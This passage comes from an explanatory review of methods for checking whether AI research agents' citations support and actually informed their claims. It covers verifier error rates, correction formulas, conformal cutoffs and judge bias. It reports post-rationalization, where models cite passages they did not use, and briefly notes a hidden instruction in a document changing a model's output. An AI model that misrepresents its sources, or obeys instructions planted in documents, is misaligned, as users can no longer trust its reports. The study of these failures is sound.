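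Onweller and colleagues' third measure, which they call factual accuracy, measures support. The judge gave a 0 if the page contradicted the facts or did not mention them, or if the judge was unsure, so a sentence that failed can still be true. Some failures may also occur because the program pairs one citation with several sentences and tests each source alone. The choice of judge also affects the results. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that different verifiers marked from about 3 to 18 percent of the same citations as unsupported.

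The study describes 130 research questions, but each model may have received only about 30, since the share of questions on which a model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth.

### Whether more searching weakens support

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two of the models could make for a report. These are the shares of citations that supported the facts:

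| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares with working links and relevant sources stayed above 92 percent throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models had too much information to combine accurately.

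Part of the fall could instead have occurred because the support judge received only part of each page. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper mentions no limit for the support judge. If it received the same shortened text, it would have marked any fact from later in the page as absent.

A fixed cutoff on the page text shown to the judge would lower scores at every depth, so it could explain a fall only if longer searches led the models to cite facts from further down the page. This is plausible, because a model with two tool calls can do little more than read search results, while one with 150 can work through long reports. Relevance would stay high, since the opening of a document usually reveals its topic. But the cutoff would have to affect GPT-5.4 far more than Claude Opus 4.6, whose support fell by only 22 points. A rerun in which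 the judge sees the full pages would show whether the cutoff caused the fall.

Longer reports may also have more uncited sentences before each citation, so the pairing rule would test more sentences against sources that the model did not cite for them. Some of the samples also seem small. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 at 10 calls, 92.3 percent for relevance and 74.4 percent for support, match 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be explained by chance alone, but the experiment cannot show how much of it comes from the model's mistakes and how much from a harder test.

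### Where research agents introduce errors

Each model in that study worked alone, but many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, which are language models with separate tasks. Typically, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A fact or its citation can get lost each time one agent passes text to another.

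Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find the agent responsible for an unsupported sentence. They assume that everything an agent received was correct, and test only whether its output follows from that input:

1. A judge model looks in the agent's input for every passage that supports the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. The judge sets aside passages without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
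3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is an uncited output.
4. The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these are not enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

If the sentence passes, the program moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original document. It reads the documents from the system's logs instead of downloading them again, so paywalls and changed pages don't distort the result.

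The researchers applied this to three open-source systems on 20 research questions:

| System | Citation recall of the final report | Share of errors by agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% |

The program attributed most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although the orchestrator made a mistake in only 31 percent of the sentences sampled from its output, compared with 71 percent for the researcher. One reason is that some of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the program works backward from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the program attributes the error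 to the orchestrator. The table therefore shows which agent made the last mistake, though another agent may have made an earlier one that led to it.

The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70 percent of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation problems, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the numbers of internal notes instead of the original documents. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open-weight model for every agent, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often gave a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

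Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's searcher had an error rate of 3.8 percent when extracting text from single documents, but 62 percent when summarising all the documents a search found. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate test, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

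On 50 questions, the extracts and the instruction each raised citation recall from 64.5 to about 70 percent without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors are three to four points, so this gain could be due to chance. Citation precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent with the extracts and to 91.0 percent with the instruction.

The tracing itself is imperfect. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdict exactly matched that of human annotators 76 percent of the time.

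### Newer research systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but few published results show how often these models' citations support their claims. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

The closest recent comparison is *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which scored reports from nine deep research systems on 40 tasks. Its evidence score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 came first with 86 out of 100, followed by LongCat with 84 and Kimi K3 with 77. Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which develops LongCat.

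These scores are not percentages of supported claims, so they cannot be used to tell whether GPT-6 does better than the 48 percent that Onweller and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. The judge model also checked only selected claims against their sources. A human reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports. The automatic method agreed with the reviewer about which report was better overall in 86 percent of pairs, but it agreed about which had better evidence in only 59 percent, the lowest figure for any of the five qualities compared.

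## How reliable automatic support checks are

A verifier can miss unsupported citations and wrongly flag supported ones, and these errors rarely cancel out. Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations, of which 50 (5 percent) are unsupported. A verifier that catches 90 percent of the unsupported citations but wrongly flags 10 percent of the supported ones will flag 45 unsupported citations and 95 supported ones. The measured rate of unsupported citations is then 14 percent, nearly three times the true rate.

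### Correcting a reported rate

The reported rate combines the correct flags and the false alarms:

reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.05. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. This verifier's uncorrected estimate is too high when the true rate is below 50 percent and too low when it is above 50 percent.

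The correction works only if researchers know the verifier's catch rate (the share of unsupported citations it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of supported citations it flags) for the data at hand. They measure both by checking the verifier's judgments against human labels on a sample of citations. The sample can contain a larger share of unsupported citations than the real data, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues show, but both rates must be the same in the sample as in the real data.

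Small departures from this condition matter when the true rate is low. If the false-alarm rate on the new data is 12 percent instead of 10, the verifier reports 15.9 percent and the formula returns 7.4 percent instead of the true 5 percent. If the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, the formula returns a negative number.

Chance errors in the labelled sample also carry over into the corrected rate. If people label 100 supported and 100 unsupported citations, the 95 percent interval around the corrected rate of 5 percent runs from zero to about 12 percent, however many citations the verifier then checks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues examined seven judges on a public dataset of votes comparing chatbots. They found that none was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile, because estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels would have been more precise. On an easier benchmark,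 even a small judge model was accurate enough.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system in a comparison can rank the systems in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

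The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This judge graded correctness, not support, but the same arithmetic applies to support judges. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and reporting them with the results.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that a verifier's error rates, if measured on a convenient sample, can be wrong for a rate that gives more weight to widely viewed items when those items are also harder to judge. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one test it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from such a result.

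### Five verifiers on the same citations

The range of 3 to 18 percent that Goo and colleagues reported for unsupported citations came from using five verifiers to check answers to questions about scientific literature. Four open-weight models wrote the answers, using either a plain prompt or the published prompts of two research systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. For the same answers, the strictest verifier gave a rate three to six times as high as the most lenient one.

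The researchers also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with human labels. Here "recall" is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and "specificity" is the share of unsupported claims that it flags:

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 10% |
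| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 75% |

The correction formula gives impossible results with these error rates. On SciFact, DeBERTa-NLI flagged 75 percent of supported claims and 97 percent of unsupported ones. At the same error rates, it would have flagged at least 75 percent of the citations in the research answers, but it flagged no more than about 18 percent. The formula would therefore return a true rate of unsupported citations of about −260 percent. For the more lenient AttrScore-3B, which flagged 3 percent, it would return −16 percent. The verifiers must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of good citations in the research answers than of supported claims in SciFact, perhaps because the answers stayed closer to the wording of their sources.

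Goo and colleagues attribute much of the range to strict verifiers rejecting good citations. This is plausible, but nobody labelled the research answers by hand, so the true rate of good citations in them is unknown.

The verifiers also disagreed about which citations to flag. Of 300 citations, AttrScore-3B flagged 13 and DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53, and the published agreement rates imply that they shared 9 flags. Their agreement on flags, which is twice the number of shared flags divided by their combined total, was 18 ÷ 66, or 0.27. Across the three pairs of verifiers in this test, agreement on flags ranged from 0.27 to 0.30, whereas agreement on which citations to accept ranged from 0.90 to 0.96.

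Some of this disagreement reflects different cutoffs. When one checker flagged 13 citations and another flagged 53, their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39. But GPT-4o flagged 20 citations and shared only 5 flags with AttrScore-3B, although their agreement could have reached 0.79. The estimates are also imprecise because there were so few flags.

On SciFact, these three verifiers ranked the claims similarly well, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. A user could therefore choose any of them and set a cutoff to suit the task.

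### Setting a cutoff with a guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues propose a guard that uses split conformal prediction to set a cutoff for the verifier's score, which estimates how likely the cited passage is to support the claim. If the score is at or below the cutoff, a keyword search looks for a better passage among those the system retrieved, and the verifier checks the best candidate. If that passage also fails, the guard flags the citation for a person to review.

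The cutoff comes from citations that people have already labelled as unsupported:

1. The verifier scores each of these n calibration citations.
2. A program sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The user chooses a tolerance, which is the share of unsupported citations that may slip through.
4. The program computes k = (n + 1) × (1 − tolerance), rounded up, and uses the k-th lowest score as the cutoff.

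With 19 calibration citations and a tolerance of 10 percent, k is 20 × 0.9, or 18, so the cutoff is the 18th lowest score.

If a new unsupported citation comes from the same kind of data as the 19 existing ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. The guard flags the citation if its score takes one of the lowest 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90 percent. Ties can only raise this probability, because the guard also flags scores equal to the cutoff.

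The argument holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of verifier, as long as the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 scores is equally likely. It also requires enough calibration data, because with fewer than nine citations and a 10 percent tolerance, k is larger than n and the guard has to flag everything.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples. With 19 calibration citations, about four samples in ten give a cutoff that catches less than 90 percent of unsupported citations, and about one in twelve gives a cutoff that catches less than 80 percent. Larger samples reduce this variation.

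The guarantee also doesn't limit how many good citations the guard flags. A verifier that gave random scores would meet it by flagging about 90 percent of all citations, good and bad. The guarantee limits the share of bad citations that slip through, not the number, so 10 percent could mean 5 out of 50 or 50 out of 500. The proof covers only the first check, so an unsupported claim could still escape if the verifier wrongly accepts the replacement passage.

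### When the calibration data are too easy

Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on QASA, a dataset of questions about research papers, by pairing claims with other passages from the same paper. With a target of 90 percent, the guard caught 90 percent of held-out pairs of this kind. At the same cutoff, it flagged only about 3 percent of OpenScholar's citations and 6 percent of PaperQA2's, so it seemed to need little human review.

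But most of these mismatched passages were easy to spot. The verifier gave them an average score of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the 71 unsupported claims in SciFact, whose passages are on topic but contradict the claim. The cutoff that caught 90 percent of the mismatched passages caught only 37 percent of the unsupported SciFact claims.

Raising the cutoff from 0.42 to 0.83 brought the catch rate on SciFact back to 90 percent, but at that cutoff the guard would flag about 46 percent of the research systems' citations. Goo and colleagues consider the SciFact claims close to a worst case and expect real errors to fall between the two sets.

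They advise users to recalibrate by labelling at least 200 flagged citations from their own system. A random sample of all the system's citations would be safer, because flagged citations exclude the unsupported ones that the verifier scored highly. Only unsupported citations count towards n, so if 5 percent of the system's citations are unsupported, labelling 200 random ones adds about ten to n.

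### Passages that are cut too short

A verifier can also fail because a program shortens the source before the verifier receives it. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had compiled from them. Cochran preregistered the main comparison but added the check of individual claims later.

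The scoring program cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. Passages from the papers were about 2,500 characters long and wiki excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from the first system and none of the 241 from the wiki. Cochran then scored the same claims again with the full passages:

| Cited claims rated as supported | Passages from papers | Wiki |
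|---|---|---|
| First run, with the cut | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| Rerun on full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |

Checking against the full passages instead of the cut ones changed 57 of the 132 verdicts for the first system. Language models can give different verdicts on the same input, but rerunning the check on the cut passages changed only 19.

Two annotators had exposed the fault by labelling 100 of the claims using the full passages. The first run had marked as unsupported 14 claims that both annotators called supported. All 14 cited a passage longer than the limit, and for 13 of them, some of the claim's key terms appeared only in the part that was cut off. With the full passages, the program rated 10 of the 14 as supported and 4 as partly supported.

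The corrected program still agreed with the annotators on only 65 and 69 of the 100 claims, because it was stricter about partial support. The annotators labeled 78 percent of the first system's claims as supported, compared with 78 or 86 percent of the wiki's. The first automatic comparison had put the wiki 21 points ahead and the second 12 points behind, but the annotators found little or no difference.

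Goo and colleagues also warn that checking only the start of a passage can make the rate of unsupported claims look several times higher than it is. They divide each passage into overlapping 600-character windows and accept a claim if any window supports it. This finds support anywhere in the passage, but it can miss support that depends on combining details from distant parts.

### Judges that follow their own knowledge

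A judge given the complete source may still rely on its prior knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by instructing judges to mark an answer to a question correct if it matched the reference answer, whether or not the reference was true.

The researchers replaced each reference with a wrong one. For example, for a question about a goalkeeper, they changed Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, a random person who isn't a footballer, or to Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative. They wrote one candidate answer to match the original reference and one to match the replacement, then paired each candidate with each reference. A judge that followed the reference would score 100 percent with either one, while a judge that relied entirely on its own correct knowledge would score 100 percent with the originals and 0 percent with the replacements.

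Thirteen models judged answers from four datasets. The largest drops were mostly on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
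| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(The original reference appears twice because the two tests used different sets of questions.)

The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the replacement. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own belief, so the judges could follow the instructions when nothing conflicted with their beliefs. The drop was larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, which models have probably learned less firmly.

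Better prompts helped only partly. On SciQ with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points with the standard prompt and by 34.1 points with firmer instructions. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it did reduce the drop for plausible replacements.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. In some model families, larger models were no more reliable, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, so the problem may be much smaller for current models. The random replacements are also stranger than most errors in real sources. The study tested matching against short reference answers, so it doesn't measure how often judges misread a cited passage. The risk is greatest when a source contains an error that the judge recognises.

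### Missed details and missing context

An earlier benchmark shows which mistakes were common in 2024. For *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven datasets in which people had labelled whether evidence supported a claim, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on this task reached a macro-F1 of only about 80 percent. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F-measures for the two classes.)

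The researchers examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. In 66 percent of them, the model missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man had become a traitor to his party because the source described him as a leader who had fallen out of favour.

Another 26.8 percent arose because the annotators could read the whole web page, while the model received only an extract. As an example of a doubtful label, the researchers cite the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. The annotators had marked it as supported, but the researchers argue that the extract can't support it. However, the extract describes Ireland's last appearance as 24 years before 2026, or 2002, so the annotators seem to have been right.

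*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a claim's label can depend on the evidence used. Two language models labelled 800 claims from peer reviews of research papers. They labelled each claim twice, once from the authors' discussion with the reviewers and once from the paper itself, and a person settled disagreements between the models. The two sets of labels matched for only 175 claims. A verifier that reads the paper can therefore seem inaccurate only because the labels it is scored against came from the discussion.

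Some newer comparisons of verifiers don't use human labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language-model judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources and found no statistically significant difference between them in judging support. But six language models supplied the labels, so the test would miss any mistake that most models share.

### How often people disagree

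Human labels contain errors too. Cochran's two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims when they only had to decide whether a claim was supported, and on 91 when they also had to distinguish partial support, contradiction and lack of support. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training chose the same label out of four for 88.5 percent of legal claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 43 of 49 claims (87.8 percent).

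Agreement can be higher when the guidelines are detailed. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.96 between their two annotators on 300 of the peer-review claims.

Some automatic judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. For *Verifiable by Construction*, two annotators rated how well quotations supported 70 medical claims. They agreed with each other on 91.4 percent of the claims, and the judge model agreed with one annotator on 91.4 percent and with the other on 88.6 percent. This sample is small, and agreement with people can vary with the annotator and the claims. In the audit of multimodal search, the same judges matched one annotator on 90 to 95 percent of claims and the other on 80 to 90 percent, though the two annotators had labelled mostly different claims.

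Leaving out disputed cases can make a verifier look better than it is. The verifier in *GANDR* found 87.5 percent of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2 percent of its flags were correct, but these figures cover only the 131 claims that the two annotators agreed on. The disputed claims were probably harder for the verifier as well.

Disagreement among annotators matters most when unsupported citations are rare. If an annotator catches every unsupported citation but wrongly rejects 3 percent of the good ones, a true unsupported rate of 5 percent becomes nearly 8 percent in the human labels. The correction formula treats those labels as the truth, so it cannot remove this error. A second annotator can expose some of these mistakes if the two work independently and then settle their disagreements.

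## Checking whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can be correct even if the model wrote the claim from memory and then attached a retrieved passage that supports it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

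No single test establishes whether the cited document affected the answer. But if the citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the document should lead the model to change its answer or get it from somewhere else. If adding irrelevant text to the input doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change the citation either.

### The planting test

The planting test adds irrelevant text and checks whether the citation moves. In Khan and Bhuyan's version, it works as follows:

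1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one of these sentences to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

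The passage that the model cited originally stays in the input, so the model has no need to cite a different one.

In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The program then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary.

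Wallat and colleagues ran the original test in 2024 on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to write answers with citations. The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures cover only answers that repeated the copied statement.

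### Subtracting the citations that would have occurred anyway

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan added a control to the test. The model also answers with the same passages but without the planted words, and the effect of planting is the difference:

effect = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The control matters more for some versions of the test than for others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

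| Passage that receives the words | Cited without the words | Cited with the words | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited for the sentence | 0% | 14.0% | +14.0 |
| Taken from a different question | 0% | 10.8% | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 100% | 84.1% | −15.9 |

The design guarantees the zero in the top row. The program chooses a passage that the sentence did not cite, and the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same input produces the same answer, again without that citation. When the passage comes from a different question, the design does not guarantee a zero, so researchers have to run the control. Across all the models and datasets in the study, models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases when it contained no planted words.

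The bottom row shows how a raw rate can mislead. The program had selected passages that the original answer already cited, so the citation rate without planting was 100 percent and planting could not raise it. Across four datasets, the model cited 79 to 90 percent of these passages after they were altered, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

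Subtracting the control rate does not explain why their rates are so much lower than the 57 percent for Command R+. That figure comes from planting words in relevant but uncited passages, where the control rate is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The two studies used different models, prompts, rules for choosing the words and scoring methods, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

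### Models trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. That training rewards an agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. This table shows how often planting words in an uncited passage moved the citation:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
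|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For every model, the rate is much lower on RAGTruth than on the three Wikipedia-based datasets. RAGTruth uses web pages from outside Wikipedia and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which of these differences matters. A rate from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere.

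None of the agents did measurably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the reward depends on the answer and not on which passage the agent cites.

The study could easily have missed an improvement of less than about seven points. It also gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search, which they were trained to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the original model, so the two models' rates are based on somewhat different questions.

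### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan interpret the Heath Ledger case as a citation to a source the model did not use. They may be right about the plot summary, but the case doesn't show that the model did not use the Ledger article when it first cited it. The model could have taken the name from the article both times and then chosen its citation separately, by looking for a passage with similar words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this assumption would require examining the model's internal states.

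The model may also have been following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contains words that the program copied from the answer. Whether the passage supports the answer depends on which words were copied. If the program adds "opened in May 1931" to a passage about the Marrowby Bridge, the passage supports the year 1931 and citing it would be correct, but adding "the Marrowby Bridge opened" to a passage about ferries gives no support for that year. Khan and Bhuyan recognise this problem but have not checked by hand how often it occurs.

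A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the source either. A model could answer every question from memory, carefully pick the passage that best supports each answer, and pass the test every time. The 14 percent is therefore only the share of citations that four copied words redirected, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

Research on a model's internal workings gives some support to the idea that citing follows surface wording. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For example, they asked for the capital of Uganda and supplied a document that named Kampala as the capital. They then copied internal activations, the numbers that one part of the network passes to the next, from one run into the other. After each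 swap, they measured how strongly the model preferred starting a citation to ending the sentence.

Activations at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, even though the question was the same in both runs. This suggests that the network detects when a name in the question also appears in the document. Activations at the answer itself were not among those with the largest effects. When the researchers amplified by 20 percent the parts of the network that promote citing, the model added more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed, and its accuracy barely changed.

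But the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the model could recognize them by names alone. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot show that answering and citing are separate processes. They studied one small model with one document at a time.

### Removing sources

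Instead of adding text, researchers can remove it and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that does this in four steps:

1. A program splits the input documents into sources, usually single sentences.
2. It removes about half of them at random and computes the probability p that the model would still write its original answer.
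3. It repeats this with other random selections, at least 32 times in their experiments.
4. It fits a formula that predicts p from which sources are present:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sources, and v₁ is 1 if source 1 is present and 0 if the program removed it. The weight w₁ is that source's score, and b is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits this formula because, unlike a probability, it has no upper or lower limit. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough.

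The scores measure influence, not support. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, that sentence can get a high score even though it contradicts the answer. One test covered 91 cases in which an instruction hidden in a document had changed Llama-3-8B's output. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source in 90 of them.

The method can miss indirect influence. If an answer gives a person's birth year and then their age, the model can calculate the age from its own previous sentence. The method may then fail to attribute the age to the document, even though the birth year came from it.

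### When two sources contain the same fact

Suppose the county report and a newspaper both give 1931, and the model needs only one of them. The probability of its answer is 0.95 with either or both and 0.20 with neither. Removing just one leaves the probability at 0.95, so a method that removes one source at a time would give both a score of zero, even though the answer depends on the documents.

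ContextCite does better because it sometimes removes both the report and the newspaper. The log-odds are 2.94 at a probability of 0.95 and −1.39 at 0.20, a difference of 4.33. Adding the report raises the log-odds by 4.33 when the newspaper is missing and doesn't change them when the newspaper is present. A simple linear fit averages these two effects and gives each source a score of about 2.17, half of what it would get if it were the only source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may be inaccurate when many sources contain the same information.

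Such repetition is common in long documents, as Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places*. They examined a benchmark of questions about reports, financial filings and other long documents, with the location of the evidence listed for each answer. For about one in five questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere in the document, often in a sentence repeating a number from a chart.

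The researchers then selected questions that models had answered correctly and whose evidence had such copies. They masked either the listed evidence alone or every copy they had found:

| Model | Questions | Still correct, listed evidence masked | Still correct, all copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
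| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41 to 56 percent of answers persisted when only the listed evidence was masked but not when every copy was masked. Masking only the listed evidence would wrongly suggest that these answers did not depend on the document. The samples are small, and some answers persisted under both masks because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

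Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these documents with the text-only model. When the fact had copies, the listed evidence scored about a third as much as when the fact appeared only once. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source, so ContextCite was splitting the credit among them.

Masking every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. If the report and the newspaper both give 1931, masking one or both cannot establish that the model took the year from the report it cited.

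### When the model already knows the answer

A model's memory can act like another copy of the fact. If the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931, removing the report may hardly change the probability of that answer. This shows that the model could answer without the report, but it might still have taken the year from it when it was available and used memory only when it was removed.

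In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested what happens to the scores when a model learns the facts in its sources. They trained three open-weight models on cybersecurity documents and applied four scoring methods, including ContextCite, before and after training. Each question came with six passages, three from the training documents and three from other documents.

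The training changed which passages the methods ranked as most influential. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings and two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.33. With three of the methods, including ContextCite, scores also tended to fall after training.

A change in the scores may be accurate, because a passage's causal influence does fall if the model now relies on its memory. Trinh and colleagues want a supporting passage to keep its score anyway, because the knowledge in it still contributes to the answer. In practice, a low score is ambiguous, since the passage may be irrelevant or the model may already have learned what it contains.

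The researchers also tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the training documents. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This test has its own weakness, because knowing where a passage came from does not show whether the model used the passage or its memory for a particular answer.

### When a document contradicts the model's knowledge

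Researchers can also change the fact itself, as in the earlier example of altering the report's year to 1947. If the model then answers 1947, its answer came from the altered report. If it still answers 1931, it may have ignored the report, or processed it but relied more on its own knowledge.

The result therefore depends on how a model weighs documents against its own knowledge. Li, Chu and colleagues measured this in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (April 2026), using 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and arithmetic. Each question came in 13 versions, including one with no suggested answer and others in which a user, a document or both suggested a right or wrong answer.

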